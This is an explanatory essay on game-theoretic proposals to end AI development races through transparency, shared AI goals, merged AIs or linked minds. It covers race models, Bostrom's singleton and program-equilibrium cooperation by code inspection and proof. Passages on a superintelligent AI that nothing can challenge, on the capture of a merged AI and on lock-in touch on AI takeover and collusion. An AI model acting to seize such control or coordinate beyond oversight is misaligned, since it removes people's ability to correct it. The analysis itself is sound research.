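# Giving up autonomy to escape AI races: enforced transparency, shared goals, merged AIs and linked minds

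## The problem and the four kinds of arrangement proposed

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build powerful AI first, in which work on safety slows a competitor down. Most proposals for ending such a race try to persuade, pay or compel the rivals to be more careful, while leaving each in charge of itself. A smaller, more unusual group of proposals would make the rivals less separate by opening each to the other's inspection, giving their AI systems a single goal, merging those systems into one, or, at the extreme, linking human brains so closely that the people involved stop being rivals. All four are forms of coupling, meaning arrangements designed to make one agent's choices depend on another's. They all require giving up some autonomy, which is an agent's power to set its own goals, keep its own information and choose its own actions.

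The case for giving up autonomy starts from a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by acting selfishly, yet all end up worse off than if all had held back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) discuss this problem in relation to the slowdown that several heads of American AI firms called for in September 2026. They point out that a firm may be unwilling to hold back alone, for fear that its competitors will carry on.

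### The dilemma in one table

Game theorists model this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The game's name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. In the AI version, two developers each choose between taking care (testing thoroughly, holding back a system that might be unsafe) and racing. The numbers stand for whatever the developers value, and higher is better.

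| | Developer B takes care | Developer B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A takes care** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **Developer A races** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B takes care, A gets 2 for taking care and 3 for racing. If B races, A gets −1 for taking care, because it has spent resources on safety and still lost the lead, and 0 for racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that serves A best whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and both get 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. If both took care instead, each would get 2. That would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, but neither developer can bring it about alone.

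With the payoffs in the table, trust does not prevent a race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the rule that a developer should cooperate if care has a higher expected value than racing, given the probability *p* that the other developer will cooperate. Here care is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and racing is worth 3*p*. Racing is worth exactly 1 more whatever the value of *p*, so A would race even if it were certain that B would cooperate.

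Whether real AI developers face the payoffs in this table is less clear than the model's popularity suggests. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), starts with payoffs in the same order: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. It then argues that racing is far more dangerous than its advocates admit, and doubts that the winner could dominate the loser. It therefore lowers mutual racing to 1 and racing alone to 3, level with mutual restraint, and concludes that racing is no longer dominant. On those figures racing is still weakly dominant, since it does as well as restraint against a rival who holds back and better against a rival who races. But mutual restraint is now also an equilibrium, because neither developer would gain by switching to racing.

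The table fits cases where the danger is large enough that mutual racing is bad for everyone, but not so large that each developer would hold back on its own. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so a single round contains no dilemma. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, where two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Always playing unsafe is therefore worse for both once the accumulated risk of ruin passes about 13%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and selfish firms hold back without government involvement. At moderate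 risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria.

### Remedies that leave the rivals separate

Within that band there are well-tried remedies, and anyone who proposes giving up autonomy should explain why they are inadequate. The easiest is repeated dealing, which lets each developer follow the rule "take care until the other races, then race for ever". John Nash noted in his comments on Flood and Dresher's draft that this rule is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. In the table above, a developer that races first gets 3 once and 0 from then on, while one that keeps taking care gets 2 every round. Taking care gives the higher expected total if the chance of a further round is above one in three, which is not a demanding condition. Reputation allows outsiders to punish cheating too, since customers or partners can refuse to deal with a firm that has cheated someone else.

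Contracts and law change the payoffs. A penalty greater than 1 for racing would make care the dominant strategy for both developers. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not generally race to the bottom on safety: regulation, liability and the market have made carelessness expensive. Industries sometimes police themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear operators' inspection body has a better record than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it.

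Each of these remedies has a weakness when applied to AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, and regulators may not do much better. Much of the harm would fall on third parties, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for. The remedies would work worst if capability jumped suddenly, because liability and market feedback would arrive too late and the race would look more like a game played once, with no future rounds at stake.

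Even so, Askell and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They list five things that favour cooperation. The first is trust, and the other four correspond to the four numbers in the table: a larger shared gain when everyone takes care, a smaller loss for a developer who takes care alone, a smaller prize for one who races alone, and a worse result when everyone races. They also warn that a one-shot table tends to be too pessimistic, because real races unfold over many interactions. One of their suggestions, that companies open more of AI development to oversight, is already a mild form of coupling.

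### Four ways of tying rivals together

Inspection takes away the least autonomy, because developers give up only information. Capability transparency lets rivals see how far along each other's AI is, and decision transparency lets them see the rule, program or model by which each other decides. Neither changes the payoffs in the table, but they change what a choice can depend on. Learning that B has taken care does not give A a reason to do the same, because A still prefers 3 to 2. Inspection helps when B's choice responds to A's. If each developer commits to "care if, and only if, you do the same", and each can check the other's commitment, the outcomes where only one takes care are ruled out. Each developer then gets 2 if both take care and 0 if neither does. Capability transparency alone has a weaker effect, which is to shorten the time a developer that cheats can benefit from the payoff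 of 3 before its rival reacts.

A common goal takes away an agent's own aims. It changes the payoffs by changing each AI's utility function, the numerical scale that represents what the AI wants. Suppose both AIs value the average of the two developers' payoffs. Mutual care is then worth 2 to each AI, either lopsided outcome is worth 1, and mutual racing is worth 0. Care is now dominant, because it beats racing by 2 to 1 if the other AI takes care and by 1 to 0 if it does not. Each AI still exists and makes its own decisions. But the developers' interests have not changed, and a developer who secretly gave its AI the old selfish goal could still collect the payoff of 3.

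In a merger, one AI replaces two or more and pursues a compromise between their goals. The writer Wei Dai has argued that AIs could strike such a bargain more easily than people can. Since only one player remains, there is no longer a game, and the merged AI picks whichever of the table's four cells it ranks highest. That is mutual care if it gives both sides equal weight. One party's goals would still be served better by racing alone, but no independent agent remains to act on that temptation.

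A merged AI still chooses on behalf of two sets of interests, but a close enough link between two people's brains would make them one subject. That subject would receive both the 3 and the −1 in a lopsided cell of the table, so there would be nobody to exploit. The end point of this proposal is a hivemind, a group of minds so closely linked that the group, rather than the member, is the main agent. A weaker link would do much less. A device that only carried messages from one brain to another would be a form of inspection, or simply a faster way to communicate.

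### Hobbes, the singleton and Moloch

The idea that people might escape a destructive rivalry by ceasing to govern themselves is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes set it out in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, the seventeenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that promises to keep the peace fail because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Joining a large group does not help if each member follows their own judgment, and a temporary alliance falls apart once the common enemy has gone. Hobbes then listed six differences between human beings and bees and ants, which live together without a government. One is that among these creatures the common good is the same as the private good, so each serves all by serving itself. This is the second arrangement, a common goal. Hobbes thought human beings could not achieve it because they compete for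 honour and enjoy what they have mainly by comparison with others.

Hobbes's own remedy was closer to merger. Everyone gives all their power to one person or assembly, which reduces their many wills to one. Each says to every other, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself", on condition that the other does the same. He says this is more than agreement and is "a real unity of them all". The subjects remain separate people with their own private appetites, but they are united in matters of common peace and safety.

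The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a journal printed in 2006. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and their holders would also count as a singleton. So might a moral code that spread because its followers favoured one another and could monitor compliance. A common goal or sufficiently thorough inspection might therefore have the same result as a merger.

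Bostrom favoured a singleton, provided it is a good one, mainly because it could solve coordination problems that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve. These include arms races, a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources, a state or clique using a decisive technological lead against everybody else, and evolutionary pressures that lead life to a dreadful outcome. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown in scale from bands to states to international bodies. That trend seems weak evidence that a singleton will form, since every earlier enlargement left rivals outside.

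Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the argument its most widely read form in the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He takes the name Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for the effects of uncontrolled competition. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who do so prosper and the rest must copy them or disappear. In the end, the competitors rank much as they did before, but they have lost what they valued. One of his examples is an island of rats that at first have time for art. As the population nears the limit of what the island can feed, rats that give up art to forage outbreed the others, until no rat makes art. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and deliberate coordination have held this process back so far, and that technology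 will weaken most of these restraints.

A sole ruler with no competitors would be free of such pressure, but Alexander concedes that the ruler might be Stalin. A human ruler is never quite free of it anyway, because generals and officials can replace him. Alexander therefore proposes a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is so far ahead that nothing can challenge it.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too gloomy because he appears to assume entirely selfish behaviour, and that even if people were 95% selfish, niceness could win. A little goodwill is enough only where the temptation is small, so this is a fair complaint about many everyday traps but does not settle the AI case. On the table above, a developer would have to give its rival's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own before care became the better choice, which is well above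 the 5% that Nintil suggests.

### Three possible costs

The first loss is pluralism, the continued existence of many independent agents with different values and ways of living. Bostrom points out that when one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and its neighbours offer a working example of something better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these checks would apply. He adds that a singleton could contain great variety, as a liberal democracy does, and might deliberately encourage it. One of the main disputes between advocates and critics is whether variety that exists by permission is as good as variety that can defend itself.

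Capture occurs when one party to a shared arrangement, or the AI that runs it, controls the arrangement for its own ends. Judging by the table, a merged AI could be captured by changing only the weight it gives each party's interests, even if everything else worked as designed. If A's interests get more than three-quarters of the weight, the AI's highest-ranked cell changes from mutual care to the one in which A gets 3 and B gets −1. B would then be worse off than in the race, where it got 0.

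Lock-in is a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change. Hobbes knowingly accepted it. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he argued that subjects cannot make the sovereign's power conditional, because if they later claimed a breach, there would be no judge to rule on it and they would be back to settling disputes by force. Hobbes's sovereigns could still die or lose a war. Bostrom suggests that a future singleton might be stable for ever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it began. He also lists improved surveillance, including reliable lie detection, among the technologies that could help a singleton to form.

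## Theory: what happens when rivals can see each other's progress

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Capability transparency could also help, because a developer that can see a rival's progress need not assume the worst. Later models suggest that the effect of transparency depends on how much luck decides the race, whether developers can react to what they see, and who chooses what to reveal.

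### The choice between safety and speed

In the 2013 model, each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − *s*, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everybody.

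A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by an amount Δ. If the follower holds back, the leader wins, and the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. It therefore holds back if

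*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give this formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The follower could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff from winning would then be 0.2, the same as the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it already expects from losing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake at just under 0.4 and do better than the 0.3 it would get by holding back. With a lead of 0.6 and the same enmity, Δ/*e* is 1.2, so the leader can take every precaution and still win.

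If *e* = 0, the follower has no reason to overtake at any lead and the leader takes full precautions, so a fully shared goal removes the race in this model. If both teams choose full safety, each gets the highest possible payoff, 1, so neither has a reason to change, however the winner is determined. The paper's formula for teams that know only their own capability does not show this, because it sets safety equal to capability when *e* = 0.

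A nearly shared goal is less reliable. With *e* = 0.05 and a lead of 0.01, the leader's safety is only 0.2. Such close races are rare, and the average risk of disaster is about 5% if capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. But two well-matched teams could still cause a disaster over a small disagreement.

### Why more information made the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows everyone's. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum µ. Since skipping precautions can add at most 1 to a score, a larger µ means that skill counts for more. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

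| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning without cutting safety. If it cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a loss. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(2*e*), which means full safety in three of the four rows.

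When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks. A team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. But a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, and both are unlikely to be weak when µ is large. When the teams know each other's capabilities as well, any close race is dangerous, including one between two strong teams. Close races are far more common than races between two weak teams. With *e* = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if they know both.

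The last row of the table is an exception. Where skill matters little and enmity is moderate, most teams that know only their own capability think they are weak enough to gamble, while openness at least reassures those with a clear lead. At *e* = 0.5, openness is safer than private knowledge until µ reaches about 1.7. So even in the original model, the finding that transparency is dangerous does not always hold, although complete ignorance is never the worse choice.

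It is also hard to keep teams ignorant of their own capability. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would produce it. A company that sells AI systems today has at least some idea of its own capability, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

More competitors usually make matters worse. With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, from 33% to 67% if each knows only its own, and from 42% to 67% if each knows every team's. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore favoured encouraging teams to merge, and suggested joint projects and common aims to reduce enmity. In most of these examples, the number of teams and the enmity between them both affect the risk more than revealing or hiding capabilities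 does.

### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model, a team with a score of 0.501 always beats a team with 0.500. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) replaces this with a contest in which a higher score only makes victory more likely. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much more likely. A team whose score is higher by 0.1 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5, 73% when *m* is 10, and more than 99% when *m* is 50. When *m* is infinite, the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

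Emery and his co-authors found that when rivals can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners on safety if they are close. When the race is highly decisive, the danger from close rivals can outweigh the benefit from distant ones. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners helps less. Teams that know they are far apart then quickly become safer, and only close rivals keep taking large risks. Teams that cannot see each other become careful more slowly, because they never learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning.

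In a simulation with *e* = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, openness was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. That threshold should not be applied to other cases. At those values of *e* and µ, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49.5% with or without openness, so a little luck was enough to make openness safer. Where skill matters more, openness adds more risk to begin with and would probably need more luck to become the safer option.

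Emery and colleagues suggest that if developers can reach powerful AI by adding computing power to known methods, small leads may be decisive and secrecy about performance may reduce risk. Sharing information about capabilities is more likely to help if there are many possible routes and nobody knows which will work. This is a problem for inspection schemes, because showing who is ahead would do the most harm when calming the race matters most.

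They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, the risk rises, whatever the teams know. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that human players who fell behind were also tempted to cut corners.

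### When the disaster is worse than losing

Armstrong and his co-authors limited enmity to 1, so for the most hostile team, a disaster could never be worse than a rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues removed that limit to ask whether self-interest might lead states to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with no risk. The states' choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how uncertain the technology is. If the harm from losing control is great enough, both states prefer to pause.

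In a simplified example, the states are equally capable, and there is a 15% risk of catastrophe if one or both of them race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A state that races beats one that pauses, and two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.3. If the rival races, the risk is 15% whatever the state does, so pausing only gives up the chance of winning, and racing is better however large *C* is.

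Two equal states can therefore be stuck in a race even though both would prefer a mutual pause, because each fears that the other would take advantage of it. Roussel and his co-authors call this situation Trust. A state with a large lead may be able to pause and still win. If the states are nearly equal and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, the only stable outcome is a race. Greater uncertainty about the technology made pausing rational in a wider range of conditions, which fits the findings on luck.

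Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as very harmful. Their evidence includes open letters and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But the model depends on how harmful uncontrolled AI seems to the governments that would have to make the choice, and letters and polls are weak evidence of that.

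Other models have bleaker results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI at an expected loss, as they compete for a decisive advantage. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), that model also shows that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes towards speed, which is another argument for merging teams.

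The disagreement with Roussel and his co-authors may be smaller than it looks. A larger catastrophe is a reason for restraint only if restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a developer expects its rival to go ahead regardless, it faces much the same danger either way and might as well try to win. The developer most needs to know whether its rival will stop when it does, and it can't learn that from a report on the rival's current capability.

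### When rivals can react to what they see

The case for transparency is stronger when developers can respond to each other over time. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

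In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with that exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using existing technology does not. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the extra profit from continuing would be too small to justify the risk.

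If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, it can be rational for both firms to race for ever, which makes disaster certain. In the paper's worked example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average when both firms race, but endless racing is self-enforcing only if the average delay is more than 15 units. Even fairly poor monitoring would therefore rule it out.

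Faster monitoring can do harm when firms do not trust each other to be rational. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. The firms might still agree to stop together on a set date, but each is tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. The faster the news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast news solves this problem by making it safe enough to stop first. In the worked example, if each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, cutting the average delay below 2.3 units of time destroys the agreement, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6. The harm disappears if that chance is above roughly 12%, so in this example it requires extreme distrust.

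In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a danger of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it. The firms can avoid all danger by advancing no faster than safety research. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat that any cheating will lead to a permanent race can keep them to this pace. But a firm's newest models stay internal for a time before release, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices.

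The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the danger. In one of the paper's illustrations, safety advances at half a racing firm's speed, and a racing firm's profits grow about sevenfold in one unit of time if its rival stands still. With those values and a constant risk rate whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing is impossible at rates below 0.5 and can survive any delay at rates of 1 or more. In between, the longest delay is about 0.09 units at a rate of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9. Rivals therefore need to see each other's unreleased models soonest when the danger is only moderate.

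Even then, a mutual race remains an equilibrium, whatever the delay. Transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. A firm also still has to wait for its rival's next move, whereas programs that could read each other's decision rules would not. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can cause premature deployment, but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's early mistakes.

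### Safety warnings that also reveal progress

Developers reveal only some of their progress. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI may want to warn the people who can protect against it, but competitors can also learn about the company's progress from the warning, because only an advanced AI is likely to have such an ability. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the company began helping defenders repair them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

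*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives this as an example of the problem, though public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Most other models take as given how much rivals can observe, and Ding counts *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026) by Biais, Landier and Vives among them. In Ding's model, the laboratory with the evidence decides whether to publish it.

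The laboratory knows whether it has verified evidence of a hazard, and whether it has reached an advanced stage at which a rival could still catch up. If it publishes a warning, defenders act and an accident becomes less likely. The rival then decides whether to speed up its research. The warning confirms the hazard, which makes speeding up less attractive, but it also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, which has the opposite effect. In the worked example, 70% of laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced.

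If the rival always sped up after a warning, advanced laboratories would usually keep quiet because they have the most to lose. Warnings would then come mainly from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. In the model's equilibrium, the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others, and advanced laboratories withhold evidence more often than the rest. If a laboratory's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would instead discourage the rival. Emery and his co-authors found much the same division between close and distant rivals.

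Paying laboratories to report hazards has mixed results. In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival speeding up raises it by 4, so warnings help as long as fewer than 75% of them cause the rival to speed up. Ding's figures show the effect of different subsidies on the overall chance of an accident, which would be 3.6% without any warnings:

| Arrangement | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
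|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, no subsidy | 11% | −0.020 |
| Public warnings, subsidy of 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| Public warnings, subsidy of 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| Public warnings, subsidy of 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| Public and confidential channels, subsidy of 3.25 | 8% | −0.159 |

A moderate subsidy leads laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise withhold. A larger subsidy produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival speed up so often that the benefit shrinks and then reverses. A regulator might miss this, because the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at exactly 60% up to a certain level of subsidy.

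Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model. A laboratory that publishes a warning has to pay for verification and may lose to its rival. Its only benefit is protection from an accident that would hurt it too, so it publishes only if that protection outweighs the extra danger from the rival. This reasoning fails if the laboratory also gains publicity or legal protection from a warning, or if the warning protects its own customers while the faster race endangers other people.

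Ding then adds a confidential channel through which a laboratory can warn some defenders without its rival finding out. In the example, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose this channel, even though it protects fewer people. More laboratories report, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

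On the same figures, requiring every laboratory to publish its evidence would raise the overall risk of an accident by 0.2 percentage points, because the rival would know that 70% of warnings came from advanced laboratories and would speed up after every warning. The risk would instead fall by 0.4 points if every laboratory had to report through the confidential channel. That gain depends on the channel never leaking to the rival, which the model assumes but which would be hard to guarantee in practice.

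## Theory: what happens when agents can read each other's decision rules

A developer that could read its rival's decision rule, and not just a report on the rival's progress, would know whether the rival would stop if the developer did. Suppose a program makes each developer's choice, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Game theorists have studied this kind of transparency since the 1980s. It can make mutual care stable even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, without penalties or shared goals.

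### A program that takes care only with its copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a simple example. Each player submits a program to a computer, which runs both. A program's instructions are text, so one program can read another as a file. Both players submit the same rule: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, take care. Otherwise, race."

As before, each player gets 2 if both take care and 0 if both race, while a player who races alone gets 3 and one who takes care alone gets −1. If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs take care and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts don't match and B's program races. A then gets 0 if its new program races and −1 if it takes care. Both are worse than 2, so A has no reason to change its program, and the same is true for B. Tennenholtz calls such a stable set of programs a program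 equilibrium.

In the ordinary game, racing is dominant because A can switch to it while B's action stays the same. Here A can't change its program without also changing what B's program does. This holds only if the computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. If A could swap its program after B's had read it, A would race and get 3.

People already make cruder commitments of this kind. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites legal contracts, which each side honours on condition that the other does, and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price. Price-matching promises can keep prices at the level a monopolist would charge, so the cooperation benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

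Cooperation that depends on matching texts is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a single comment to one copy would make the other copy race against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two AI companies wrote their programs separately, the texts would almost certainly not match, however willing the companies were to cooperate. Each could keep a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs to include.

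Another approach is to run the other program and see what it does. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that, with a small probability, say 5%, takes care without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain takes care, and all the others copy it. Against this program, a player whose program always races would get 0.15 on average, compared with 2 for submitting the same program as its opponent. The method works on code that nobody can interpret, as long as it can be run. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), however, it works poorly with more than two players, because a program that has to run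 several others may never finish.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, takes care if it can prove that the other program will take care with it, and races otherwise. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. They call it "defect unless proof of cooperation", shortened here to "the strict program". If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit the strict program, because it takes care only if the other program will too.

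When two strict programs meet, both take care if the length limit is large enough, though this result is less obvious. A's program takes care only if it can prove that B's will, and B's takes care only if it can prove that A's will. A's program therefore seems to need a proof that B's can prove that A's can prove, and so on, and no finite proof could contain the whole chain. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what would happen, about 95% guessed that the searches would fail and the programs would race.

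The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof. The theorem is that the system can then prove the statement. Here, the statement is "both programs take care". Anyone who reads the two programs can see that if this statement had a short enough proof, both searches would find it, so both programs would take care and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof, and both programs find it.

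The theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs take care." Call this sentence *L*, and suppose that it has a proof. A computer can check proofs, so it is also provable that *L* has one. Together, *L* and that fact give a proof that both programs take care. The programs find this proof and take care. So if *L* has a proof, both programs take care, which is what *L* states. This argument therefore proves *L*, and since *L* has a proof, both programs take care.

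A matching argument for mutual racing would fail, because the strict program races when it finds no proof. A proof that both programs would race would not cause either to race.

Cooperation by proof is much less fragile than cooperation by matching texts. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. Programs can also cooperate without being certain of what the other will do. In one of Critch and colleagues' variants, each program looks for a proof that the other will take care with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, takes care with probability *q* itself. When *q* is 95%, both programs take care in at least 90% of cases.

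Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, but if both programs began with the known proof, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run a version with a more sensible search, though they leave this as an open problem.

FairBot also takes care with a program that always takes care. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since racing would earn 3 instead of 2. Their improved program, PrudentBot, takes care only if it can prove that the other program will take care with it and that the other program would race against one that always races. PrudentBot takes care with itself and with FairBot, but races against programs that always take care. A developer that took care on principle would therefore be safer if PrudentBot could not read its decision rule.

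### Why trusting programs do worse

A trusting program reverses the strict program's rule and takes care unless it can prove that the other will race. It never exploits anyone, but when two of them meet, both race if the length limit is large enough. Löb's theorem applies again, this time to the statement "both programs race". A proof of that statement would make both programs race, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof.

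Critch and colleagues suspected that the strict program would exploit the trusting one, but left the question open. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves their suspicion correct for a specific proof system. That system treats "take care" and "race" alike, so swapping the two terms throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image, such as the strict and trusting programs, must therefore make opposite choices when they meet. Nobody can exploit the strict program, so it must be the one that races. It gets 3, and the trusting program gets −1.

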